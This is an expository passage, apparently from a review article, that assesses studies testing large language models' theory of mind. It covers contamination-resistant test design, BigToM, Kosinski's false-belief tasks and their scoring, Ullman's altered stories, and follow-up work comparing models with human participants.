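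Musawi and Lu propose four requirements for a test that resists contamination. It should measure a definite ability. Its items should keep changing, so that having seen old ones gives no advantage. New items should measure the same ability at the same difficulty, and they should take almost no effort to produce. Their example is the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 1 turns "ab" into "bc". Anyone can make endless new puzzles this way, and the rule for solving them never changes.

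Musawi and Lu tested GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, in December 2024. With a simple prompt that stated the shift, it encoded or decoded 82% of ordinary English texts without error at a shift of 3, 40% at a shift of 6 and 34% at a shift of 9. For nonsense words the figures were 16%, 20% and 18%. They attribute both the gap between shifts and the gap between English and nonsense to contamination. That seems right for the gap between shifts, because a shift of 3 is the most common on the web, and someone who had mastered the rule would find a shift of 6 about as easy. The gap between English and nonsense has another possible explanation, because anyone who has decoded most of an English word can guess the rest.

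The idea applies only partly to false-belief stories. A model that learns the cipher's rule from leaked examples has acquired the ability being tested, but a model that has seen leaked Sally–Anne stories may learn only the shortcut of naming the first container mentioned. That shortcut would still work on endless new items made by putting random names and objects into one fixed plot, so the plot also has to vary in ways that change the right answer.

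### Stories built from a causal template

Gandhi and colleagues designed BigToM, a test that does this systematically. They started from a simple account of how minds work, in which people form beliefs from what they perceive and act on those beliefs to get what they want. This gave them a template with a slot for each part of a story, including what a character wants, sees, believes and does. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot. The researchers then combined the sentences in different ways, so one set could produce many stories with different right answers.

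In one set, a barista named Noor wants to make a latte for a customer who asked for oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The two versions are otherwise the same, so the first serves as a control for the second. In another control, the coworker doesn't swap the milk, and a musician starts playing instead. The test has 5,000 items, made from 25 combinations of each of 200 sets of sentences.

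Some questions are about what Noor believes, given what she saw. Others are about what she will do, and the reader has to work out her belief first to answer them. To find the probability of an action, the reader multiplies the probability of each belief she might have by the probability that she would take the action if she held it, then adds the results. Suppose you are 95% sure that Noor, who missed the swap, still thinks the pitcher holds oat milk. You estimate that she is 90% likely to use it if she thinks so, and 10% likely if she thinks it holds almond milk. The chance that she uses the pitcher is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%.

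The hardest questions instead require the reader to infer a belief from an action. The reader learns that Noor makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher, but not whether she saw the swap. She probably believes it is oat milk, since otherwise she would have gone back to the fridge. If the reader started with no idea which milk she had in mind, the same figures would raise the probability that she believes it is oat milk from 50% to 90%.

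Gandhi and colleagues gave GPT-4 credit for a false-belief story only if the model also answered the true-belief version correctly. In each cell below, the first figure is for stories that leave out the character's original belief and the second is for stories that state it ("Noor believes that the milk pitcher contains oat milk").

| What GPT-4 had to infer | No solved example | One solved example | One example with the reasoning written out |
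|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, from what the character saw | 97% / 90% | 97% / 96% | 99% / 96% |
| Action, from what the character saw | 79% / 90% | 98% / 100% | 100% / 99% |
| Belief, from what the character did | 40% / 40% | 53% / 49% | 58% / 65% |

On the first two kinds of question, GPT-4 matched or nearly matched human scores, while most of the other models struggled. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's inferences followed the human pattern but were less reliable. This conclusion is more modest than Microsoft's and rests on far better evidence.

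The last row shows why the paired scoring matters. With no solved example and the original belief left out, GPT-4 got 86% of the true-belief stories right and 53% of the false-belief ones. People got 82% and 72%. After one solved example, GPT-4's scores changed to 68% and 85%. The example came from a false-belief story, and it seems to have pushed the model towards answering that characters are mistaken. Someone who looked only at the false-belief stories would have seen a 32-point gain and might have mistaken it for a better understanding of minds.

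The obvious objection to BigToM is that GPT-4 wrote the stories it was tested on. Gandhi and colleagues reply that writing a plausible next event is easier than inferring a missing one, and that GPT-4 still made mistakes on its own stories. They also had another model, Claude 2, write a set of stories. GPT-4 scored about as well on these as on its own, and better than Claude 2 did. This is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just recognising its own writing, but language models in general may still tend to write typical stories whose endings other models can easily predict. About 3% of the stories contained errors of common sense.

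### "Utterly incapable of reasoning"

Arkoudas published *GPT-4 Can't Reason* in August 2023, five months after the Microsoft report, and reached the opposite conclusion by much the same method. Arkoudas gave GPT-4 a small number of problems, mostly self-written, and read the answers closely, without a comparison group.

The 21 problems covered subjects such as arithmetic, logic, common sense and planning. To avoid contamination, Arkoudas wrote most of them from scratch and altered the well-known ones. For a multiplication problem, Arkoudas had GPT-4 pick two random numbers in a given range, so that nobody could have prepared the question in advance. It picked 1,405 and 1,421 and got the product wrong by 480. Arkoudas often asked GPT-4 to justify its answers and pointed out its mistakes, to see whether it could correct them.

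The problem that bears most directly on common sense concerns a patient called Mable. Her heart rate was 75 beats per minute at 9 am, her blood pressure was 120/80 at 7 pm, and she died at 11 pm. The question is whether she was alive at noon. To answer it, the reader only has to add the obvious fact that people are alive until they die and don't come back afterwards. GPT-4 replied that it was impossible to say for certain. It recognised that the readings showed Mable was alive at 9 am and 7 pm, but said it would need more information about noon and recommended consulting a healthcare professional.

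The answer is bad, but one answer isn't enough to show why. GPT-4 may have failed to connect the facts, or OpenAI may have trained it to be so cautious about medicine that it hedged on any question that mentioned blood pressure. Asking the same question about a shop that was open in the morning and the evening might have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Another of the problems gives better evidence that GPT-4 can fail to apply knowledge it has. GPT-4 had to colour a network of six points with two colours so that no two connected points had the same colour. It wrongly described the network as complete, meaning that every point connects to every other, and then offered a two-colour solution. When Arkoudas asked what it knew about complete networks, it correctly stated that one with *n* points needs *n* colours, so the network it had described would need six. BrainBench lacks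 this kind of paired question, which checks separately whether the model has the knowledge it failed to apply.

GPT-4 solved none of the 21 problems, and Arkoudas judged it "utterly incapable of reasoning". Arkoudas replies to the charge of cherry-picking that looking for failures is a normal way to test a general claim. If a car has a flat tyre, the buyer won't care that the other three are fine. This reply is fair if the claim being tested is that GPT-4 reasons reliably enough for engineering or medicine. It is less convincing as support for "utterly incapable", which is also a general claim open to counterexamples. Arkoudas anticipates this objection and argues that a person who kept making such mistakes when questioned would lack basic concepts such as logical consequence, and that any good answers from that person would suggest memorisation or cheating.

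The claim that language models in general can't reason is out of date. On 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P ≠ NP had gone unproved since the late 1970s. Arkoudas's verdict was only about GPT-4, so later systems can't refute it directly. But Arkoudas also thought it implausible that a system based on a language model would ever reason as well as a trained engineer of average intelligence, and that judgement has not held up. Arkoudas was more accurate in predicting that, if models improved, it would become important to have them write proofs that a computer could check. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

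These proofs don't by themselves settle whether models understand people, because they deal with deduction, as the 21 problems did. A mathematical proof starts from explicit premises and each step follows with certainty, so a computer can verify it. When you infer from Noor's use of the pitcher that she thinks it contains oat milk, you rely on unstated premises, and the conclusion is only probable. Arkoudas makes a similar distinction. If you see a plumber's van in the neighbours' drive, you may conclude that they are having work done, but this is a guess at the best explanation, not a deduction.

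The two abilities might still improve together. Krakauer compared 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and found that a single general factor accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores, but none of the tests was about people. On four of the tests, the factor's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 64% for those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities have begun to diverge.

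### How GPT-4 rates in retrospect

Later attempts to measure general intelligence give some idea of how justified the Microsoft claim was. Krakauer used the general factor to score 19 models on a scale from 0 for the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, to 100 for the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview. GPT-4 scores 58, but the scale compares it only with other models, not with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does make that comparison. It defines artificial general intelligence as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and divides it into ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice, and GPT-4 loses many points because it couldn't process images or sound. Still, GPT-4 would fall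 far short of general intelligence under any reasonable weighting.

GPT-4 gets both of the 2 points for common sense and neither of the 2 for theory of mind. To get both common sense points, a model has to score above 85% on PIQA, the test of practical goals, and above 80% on a test of everyday moral judgements. For theory of mind, it has to reach the human scores on two tests, 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. One of their sample questions is whether Mary, who picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, is likely to know that the chips inside are mouldy.

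GPT-4's zero on this scale means that it fell short of ordinary human performance, which is hard to reconcile with "a very advanced theory of mind". It doesn't mean that GPT-4 had no grasp of other minds, because a model that scored 80% on both tests would get the same zero as one that guessed. GPT-5 gets full marks for common sense and theory of mind. It loses 43 points elsewhere, including all 10 for storing new memories.

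## False-belief tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, posted the first version of his false-belief study in February 2023, a month before Microsoft's report. He used 40 stories and a strict pass mark, whereas Microsoft's researchers relied on a few examples. He revised the study several times before *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published it in autumn 2024. Over those revisions, the score for the same GPT-3.5 model fell from 93% to 20%.

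### Why predicting text might teach a model about beliefs

In the first version, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Kosinski suggested that theory of mind could arise in a program without anyone building it in, as a by-product of training for some other task that it helps with. Language models had already picked up translation and arithmetic without their developers planning it, and networks trained on images had learned to count.

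Keeping track of beliefs also helps a model predict text. To make sense of "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to allow that Akasha may be unhappy and that Virginie may be wrong about what Floriane thinks. Kosinski later put the point more strongly in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), saying that because people's writing reflects their reasoning, personality and emotions, a program that predicts their words must model these too.

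He also drew on research showing that theory of mind correlates with language skill in people, that it develops late in those with little exposure to language, and that the two abilities use overlapping regions of the brain.

These are good reasons to look for theory of mind in language models, but "must" is too strong. Training rewards better predictions however the model makes them. If a simple pattern predicts the next word of a story as well as tracking Sam's beliefs would, the model doesn't have to track them. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires stories on which simple patterns fail, and the first version had too few of them.

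### Sixteen answers about a bag of popcorn

The published version has 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks, all newly written. In the popcorn task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model completes two sentences, one about what is really in the bag and one about what Sam tells a friend is in it. It gets the story afresh for each sentence, so its first answer can't influence its second.

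Three true-belief controls each change one fact. In one, Sam opens the bag and looks inside; in another, a friend has already told her what it contains; in the third, the label is correct. In all three, she should tell her friend that the bag is full of popcorn. Kosinski then reversed all four stories, so that the bag contains chocolate and the misleading label says "popcorn". The model must complete two sentences about each of the eight scenarios, and it solves the task only if it completes all 16 correctly.

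A program that treats every character as mistaken, or that always names the real contents, can't pass all four stories. The reversed versions also rule out a program that favours the word "chocolate".

For the first version, Kosinski also gave GPT-3.5 the popcorn story one sentence at a time and measured the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate" after each. He worried that a sentence beginning "She believes" might give away that Sam is wrong, so he used one in which she is delighted to have found the bag because she loves eating what she thinks is in it. At first "popcorn" was more likely. After the story mentioned the label and said that Sam had never seen the bag before, both words were at about 50%. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% once the story said she couldn't see inside, then fell to almost nothing when she opened the bag.

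He did the same with the story about John's cat, adding a scene in which Mark moves the cat while John watches. After John put the cat in the basket, GPT-3.5 gave an 80% probability that John would look for it there. This fell to 10% when John saw Mark move the cat to the box. The probability rose again when John put the cat back, and stayed high when Mark moved the cat while John was away. A rule that people look wherever they last put something can't explain the fall to 10%.

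The probabilities changed at the right sentences, which is better evidence than a correct final answer alone. But Kosinski traced only two stories this way, and a model can follow one story closely and still fail on a nearly identical one. GPT-3.5 failed four out of five tasks under the final scoring.

In another check in the first version, Kosinski shuffled the words of each of the two stories 10,000 times and asked GPT-3.5 to complete the same sentences. It gave the full set of right answers 3% of the time for the popcorn story and 11% for the cat story, compared with 12.5% for guessing. So word counts alone don't produce the answers. But the check doesn't rule out that the model relied on a familiar plot, because shuffling destroys the plot too.

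### How the scores fell

In the published results, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski compares with the performance of six-year-old children. Two versions of GPT-3.5 each solved 20%, and older models solved none. GPT-4 did better on the contents tasks (90%) than on the transfer tasks (60%), though children find the two types equally hard. With only 20 tasks of each type, part of that gap could be due to chance.

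The earlier versions reported very different results. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved. The figures for the later draft come from a study by Milička and colleagues that cites it.

| Model | February 2023 | March 2023 | Later draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | about 30% | about 40% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3 (January 2022) | 70% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2022) | 93% | 90% | 35% | 20% |
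| GPT-4 | not yet released | 95% | 90% | 75% |

In the February and March versions of Kosinski's paper, each task consisted of a false-belief story and its reversal, with three sentences to complete for each and no true-belief controls. Kosinski later corrected the stories on the advice of the journal's reviewers. GPT-3.5 solved about 60% of the corrected tasks without controls, and 20% when it also had to solve the controls.

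GPT-3.5 got the false-belief stories right in about 24 of the 40 tasks, but in about 16 of those 24 it made at least one mistake on a control, a near-copy of the story in which the character knew the truth. Its high score in February had depended heavily on the absence of such controls. Ullman had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-3.5 that same month by altering the stories. GPT-4 did much better on the controls, so they weakened the original claim about GPT-3.5 more than the later one about GPT-4.

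A longer test is harder to pass whatever it contains, but that explains only part of the decline. A model that passes 90% of six-answer tasks gets about 98.3% of single answers right, if its errors are independent. At that rate it would pass about 75% of 16-answer tasks, and GPT-3.5 passed 20%. The same calculation for GPT-4 starts from 95% and predicts 87%, which is much closer to the 75% that Kosinski found. (He used a March 2023 release of GPT-4 for the first figure and a June release for the second.)

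### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

A program that guessed between popcorn and chocolate each time would get all six answers right once in 64 tries, and all 16 right once in 65,536. It would have a 47% chance of passing at least one of the 40 tasks in the February version, which required six right answers per task, and a chance well under 1% in the published version, which required 16.

Strict scoring also makes modest differences between models look large. If a model gets each answer right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it solves a task with probability *p*^16. GPT-3.5's score of 20% then implies that *p* is about 0.90, and GPT-4's score of 75% implies about 0.98. A model that got 80% of single answers right would solve only about one task in 40, so a score of zero doesn't show that the older models were guessing.

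Under this scoring, steady improvement in single answers would look like a sudden jump. Pang and colleagues object that the sudden jump in newer models' scores is a sign that developers trained them on theory-of-mind tasks. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 on such tasks, but the jump is weak evidence that it did.

The estimates of 90% and 98% assume that errors are equally likely and independent. Errors aren't equally likely, because it is easier to complete the sentence about what is in the bag than the one about what Sam tells her friend. They probably aren't independent either. A model that ignores labels, for example, will make the same mistake in the original story and in its reversal.

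A program that always named what is in the bag, regardless of what Sam believed, would get all eight sentences about the contents right, and also the six in the controls about what Sam tells her friend. It would score 14 of 16, or 88%, without solving a single task. GPT-3.5's estimated 90% is hardly better, so a high share of correct single answers would prove little on this test. Without the assumption of independence, GPT-4 could have solved 75% of the tasks with anywhere from 75% to 98.4% of single answers correct, depending on how many mistakes it made in the ten tasks it failed.

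### Whether the comparison with six-year-olds is fair

Kosinski put GPT-3.5 at the level of nine-year-olds in February 2023 and seven-year-olds in March. Its score had barely changed, but he had switched sources for the children's results. A score of 43% was the average for five-year-olds in the first source, but matched children aged three and a half in the second, the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues.

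Even the final figure of six years is loose, because the age at which children pass varies so much between countries and test designs.

A bigger problem is that the percentages measure different things. The children's figure is the share of single false-belief questions they answered correctly, whereas GPT-4 had to answer all 16 of a task's questions correctly. A child with a 75% chance on each of 16 independent questions would get all of them right about once in 100 tries. Some of Kosinski's 16 are easy, so real six-year-olds would do better than that, but they would probably still fall short of 75%. The comparison is therefore unfair to GPT-4. It also favours the children because researchers often exclude those who fail the control questions.

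The true-belief stories might also be harder for children than one would expect. According to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025), children begin to fail true-belief controls around the age they master false-belief tasks. Psychologists disagree about the reason. William Fabricius thinks that children of four to six don't yet understand beliefs and use the simple rule that people who have seen everything will succeed and people who haven't will fail. *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026) defends the view that these children do understand beliefs but are confused when an adult asks them something so obvious.

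If Fabricius is right, young children pass the standard test by a shortcut much like the ones sceptics suspect in models. The opposing view is that the controls partly measure how well a child copes with odd questions. Either way, nobody can know how six-year-olds would score on Kosinski's 40 tasks without testing them.

### How much can be learned from text alone

Before Kosinski posted his first version, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) had compared a model with people on the same stories in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* They were mainly interested in how people come to understand beliefs. One theory holds that children learn about beliefs largely from language, for instance from hearing words such as "know" and "think". Researchers can use a model trained only on text to test how much of this understanding could come from language.

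They wrote 12 transfer stories in 16 versions each. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is in the kitchen. Half of the 192 passages are true-belief controls, in which the character sees the move. The versions also varied which container was mentioned first and which last, and each passage mentioned both containers twice, so that neither order nor frequency would reveal the answer. Some passages ended with where Sean "thinks" the book is, and others with where he goes to get it.

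GPT-3, in the January 2022 version that Kosinski also tested, gave the right container the higher probability in 74.5% of passages. People chose it 82.7% of the time, but that figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 online participants, most of them because they couldn't say where the object had been at the start or at the end. Among everyone who named one of the two containers, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions are reasonable, since most of the wrong answers to those check questions named neither container, which suggests that people weren't reading. But GPT-3 also failed the check on 14% of the stories, and its 74.5% includes them, so the real gap may be a little smaller than 8.2 points.

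The result also helps reconcile the versions of Kosinski's study. In February 2023 Kosinski described the model as performing like a seven-year-old, but in the published study the same model scored zero. A model that gets 74.5% of single answers right would pass a task that requires 16 correct answers less than 1% of the time, which fits the published score.

#### Forty-one models

OpenAI has since withdrawn that version of GPT-3, and a single model is a small sample. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each passage, they measured how much more probable a model made the original container than the new one. They then tested whether this depended on what the character had seen, controlling for the passage's wording and order.

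It did in 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best model, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 four years earlier.

Size was the only property that clearly predicted accuracy. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points, while the amount of training text and later training to follow instructions made no significant difference. If that trend continued, a model ten times the size of the best one would roughly match people's accuracy. Trott and colleagues also separately tested seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, but the best scored 73.4%, so size alone evidently isn't enough to match people.

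The researchers also tested how well a model's probabilities predicted people's answers. The best model accounted for 26% of the variation in human responses across items. Some of the rest must be noise that no model could predict, since the 613 participants averaged only about three for each of the 192 passages. It is more telling that, for every one of the 41 models, adding whether Sean saw the move to the model's probabilities improved the prediction of people's answers by a wide margin. If people's answers depended only on the patterns a model had learned, this extra fact would not have improved the prediction.

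The verb "thinks", by contrast, affected the models much as it affected people. Both models and people were more likely to choose the original container when a passage ended "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with John looking for the book, even if he had watched someone move it. The size of the effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Writers often use "thinks" for people who are wrong, and a model can learn this from text without working out what John saw. Kosinski was therefore right to worry that "She believes" might give away the answer, and tests that ask only what a character thinks will tend to overstate how well a model understands false beliefs.

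These findings partly support Kosinski's hypothesis. Training on text can make a model sensitive to what a character knows, and instruction training doesn't seem necessary, because the version of OLMo 2 without it was among the best. But models seem to learn this slowly from text. GPT-3 had processed about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard, and it still did worse than attentive adults. Children probably combine what they learn from language with something else, such as experience with real people or abilities they are born with.

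Trott and colleagues deliberately left out commercial models, so their results for 41 models are weak evidence of how well the best systems do in 2026. Commercial models would probably score higher, but their developers don't disclose enough about the training for anyone to tell why. The cause of GPT-4's score in Kosinski's study is similarly unclear. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human judgements as well as on text, so even a perfect score would not have shown that theory of mind is a by-product of predicting the next word.

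## Small changes to the stories, and what the failures mean

Kosinski's controls changed a story so that the character knew the truth. Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, had already tried changes of this kind in February 2023, the month Kosinski posted his first version. He took the stories about Sam's bag of popcorn and John's cat, both of which GPT-3.5 had passed, and altered each in four ways. He meant the changes to be trivial, so that anyone who understands other people would see at once how they affect the answer.

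### Eight altered stories

In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn while she reads the label "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% after the words "She believes that the bag is full of". In another, Sam can't read, and the probability of "chocolate" was 98%. In a third, a friend has told Sam to ignore the label. In the most extreme version, Sam fills the bag with popcorn and writes the misleading label herself.

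In the cat story, Ullman made the containers see-through, put the cat on them instead of in them, or had Mark phone John to say he was going to move the cat to the box. In the last version, both men leave and come back, and the question is where Mark thinks the cat is. Mark moved it to the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%.

GPT-3.5 had to complete two sentences about each story, as in Kosinski's study. One sentence mentions the character's belief explicitly ("She believes", "John thinks"). The other only implies it. In Sam's story, GPT-3.5 had to fill in what she loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, and in John's, where he will look for the cat.

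| Change to the story | Probability of the wrong answer, belief named | Probability of the wrong answer, belief implied |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| The containers are see-through | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
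| Mark tells John about the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In every row, the wrong answer is more probable when the sentence mentions a belief. Trott and colleagues later found that the word "thinks" makes models more likely to give the answer that fits a false belief, so the verb probably caused part of GPT-3.5's error.

With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 ranked the right answer, "popcorn", above "chocolate" by 58% to 36% when the sentence only implied the belief. Ullman had first reported a failure here, but published a correction after finding a double space before "Sam finds the bag" in his prompt. With the extra space, "chocolate" led by 53% to 39%. The correction removes only one error out of 16, and it does not reflect well on GPT-3.5, since no reader would change their mind about what Sam likes because of a space. But Ullman's own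 figures also need to be treated with care, because each comes from one wording of one story.

In all eight altered stories, the expected answer is the real contents or the real location. A program that ignored beliefs and always gave that answer would pass every altered story and fail both originals. GPT-3.5 failed every altered story and passed both originals. Ullman suspected that its training data contained so many stories like Sally–Anne that it had learned to say people look for things in the wrong place.

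### When a failure outweighs many successes

Ullman anticipated the objection that a few failures shouldn't count for much against many successes. He answered with the example of a machine that has memorised small products but fails on 213 × 261. A memorised table and a real method both give the right answer to 5 × 5, so only the larger product can help tell them apart.

A wrong answer to an altered story is stronger evidence of a shortcut when someone who understands beliefs would rarely give it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that such a person would get the story wrong 5% of the time, while a program that relies on a familiar plot would get it wrong 95% of the time. One wrong answer then multiplies the odds that a program is relying on the plot by 19. Twenty right answers to the standard stories hardly change those odds, because the person and the program would both get nearly all of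 them right. But if people who understand beliefs get the altered story wrong half the time, the same wrong answer multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

So the argument works only if the altered story is easy for anyone who has the ability under test. The story must not require another ability as well. A calculator with a four-digit display, for example, can't show 55,593, the product of 213 and 261, however well it multiplies. The failure must also be repeatable, since otherwise it may be only a slip.

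Repeatable failures on easy stories show that a model does not track beliefs reliably, but it may still track them sometimes.

Ullman adds that researchers should start from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none, such as in the wind or in germs. This is a good reason to distrust one's impressions of a conversation with a model. It is a weaker reason to distrust a count of right answers to fixed questions, because the scoring doesn't depend on anyone's impressions.

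### The same changes on a larger scale

Eight stories and one model are weak evidence for a general conclusion, so Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) gave 15 models six tests in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner. The tests included Social IQa; ToMi, a set of computer-generated Sally–Anne stories; short scenes with moving triangles and circles; and stories about social blunders.

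No model did well on all six. The best score on the scenes with triangles was 96%, while GPT-4 scored 27% on the social blunders, less than a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Scores tended to be higher on older tests, perhaps because researchers write harder tests as models improve, or because models have had more chances to train on the old ones. One of the six tests comes from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, and OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included items from that collection.

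For the sixth test, Shapira and colleagues wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's stories, based on Ullman's changes. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on Kosinski's original transfer stories, in which one person moves an object while another is away. It got 83.3% right when someone had told the absent character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who moved the object. It got 0% when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

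An older GPT-3 model had scored 66.7% with the transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top of containers. It may have scored higher because it often named the real location, as GPT-3 did in the tests by Sap and colleagues. That habit gains points on the altered stories and loses them on the originals, so it is a simpler explanation than a decline in models' understanding of people. GPT-4 may have been biased towards false beliefs instead, although it can't have treated every character as mistaken, since it was usually right about characters who had heard of the move. The set has only 73 transfer stories of five kinds, so the percentages are imprecise, but two scores of zero are hard to attribute to chance.

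Shapira and colleagues suggest several shortcuts that might produce these errors:

- People seldom write down what is obvious, and a story in which a character believes the truth is dull, so a model trained on human writing may prefer the surprising ending.
- Training to be helpful may teach a model to treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that the character can't read.
- On simple true-belief stories, a model can do well by repeating whichever object the story mentioned last.

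These suggestions are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately. People may well treat every detail as important too, since someone who tells a story usually mentions a label for a reason.

Shapira and colleagues also propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. This standard is too strict, because few people would pass every such task.

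### People fail half of the altered stories

Ullman did not test people on his altered stories, but Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) did, in a control study reported in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. OpenAI's models again did badly, but the 757 human participants also failed half of the alterations. People in the same project made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories.

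People failed about half of the alterations, which Ullman had assumed they would find trivial, so a model's failure on those is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. The evidence from the other half, which people passed, is no weaker. People may also have failed for different reasons than models did. Some may have skimmed, as many of Trott and colleagues' online participants seem to have done. Strachan and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can come from sticking to the familiar plot or from overlooking a physical fact such as transparency, and their results don't separate the two.

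Ma and colleagues object to the transparent bag on similar grounds, because answering correctly requires knowing what a transparent bag reveals and judging whether Sam will trust the label or what she sees. They also argue that a valid test needs a character whose belief differs from the reader's, which these stories lack. The altered stories therefore can't test false belief on their own. But every true-belief control also lacks such a character, and false-belief stories prove little without those controls.

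Some of the stories are also poorly worded. If Sam can neither see into the bag nor read the label, she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn or chocolate, so the sentence GPT-3.5 had to complete has no right ending. The model was still clearly wrong to assign a 98% probability to "chocolate".

The story about Mark is also ambiguous. After both men return, it says, "They don't know what happened in the room when they were away." The only event the story describes in the room during anyone's absence is Mark moving the cat. Taken literally, the sentence could mean that Mark doesn't know what he did, or that something else happened later that the story leaves out. Most readers would probably still expect Mark to think the cat is in the box. But the sentence makes "basket" a somewhat defensible answer, and the test would be better without that sentence.

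In the version with see-through containers, the story ends as John enters the room. If the question is what he thinks as he opens the door, the old location is the right answer, and if he has already seen the cat, he doesn't need to look for it. Ullman reports that GPT-3.5 still failed when he added that John looks carefully around the room, and in a version with ordinary containers where the cat's tail sticks out of the box. These fairer tests make it harder to blame the failure on timing.

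The results about testimony are the most convincing of Ullman's eight. In one story, a friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label, and in the other, Mark has told John about the move. The reader can get the belief from either story without picturing anything. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer a 97% probability in both cases when the sentence named a belief.

### Spelling out what a reader would infer

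If a model fails because it misses one step, stating that step in the story should correct its answer. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested this on 14 of Shapira and colleagues' stories about transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers made one small change at a time and gave the models each version 20 times.

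| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Transparent" container, nothing added | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
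| She reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Guessing between ice cream and jam would give a score of 50%, so the models' score of 20% shows that the label misled them. Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to 90%.

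The last two rows rule out two less interesting explanations for the effect of the sentence about recognising the contents. The first is that it puts more words between the label and the question, but so does the sentence about recognising what the label says, which brought GPT-4 only to 27%. The second is that it refers to Anna's mind, but so does the sentence in which she visualises what is inside, which brought GPT-4 to 56%.

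Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns. The repaired stories are no more similar to Kosinski's originals than the unrepaired ones are, so greater familiarity can't explain the improvement. The researchers also conclude that GPT-4's theory of mind is less robust than people's, because a robust reasoner would have made the missing inference without help.

One objection is that the repair supplies most of the answer. Once the story says that Anna recognises what is in the container, the model only has to infer that she is delighted about it. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from seeing something to knowing what it is belongs to theory of mind. Their experiment therefore does more to identify the step GPT-4 gets wrong than to excuse the failure.

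Still, the failure they found is much narrower than having no grasp of beliefs. When the BigToM stories stated outright that Noor saw her coworker swap the milk, GPT-4 was nearly always right about what she believed. It often missed what a character had seen when the story left the reader to infer it. Many people evidently miss this too, since Pi and colleagues note that Strachan and colleagues' participants did rather badly on the same kind of story.

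### How reasoning models do

Song and colleagues wrote in their 2026 survey that newer models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many standard tests but remain brittle when the tests are changed slightly. They cite studies from 2023 and 2024 for this, which can't show how later reasoning models perform.

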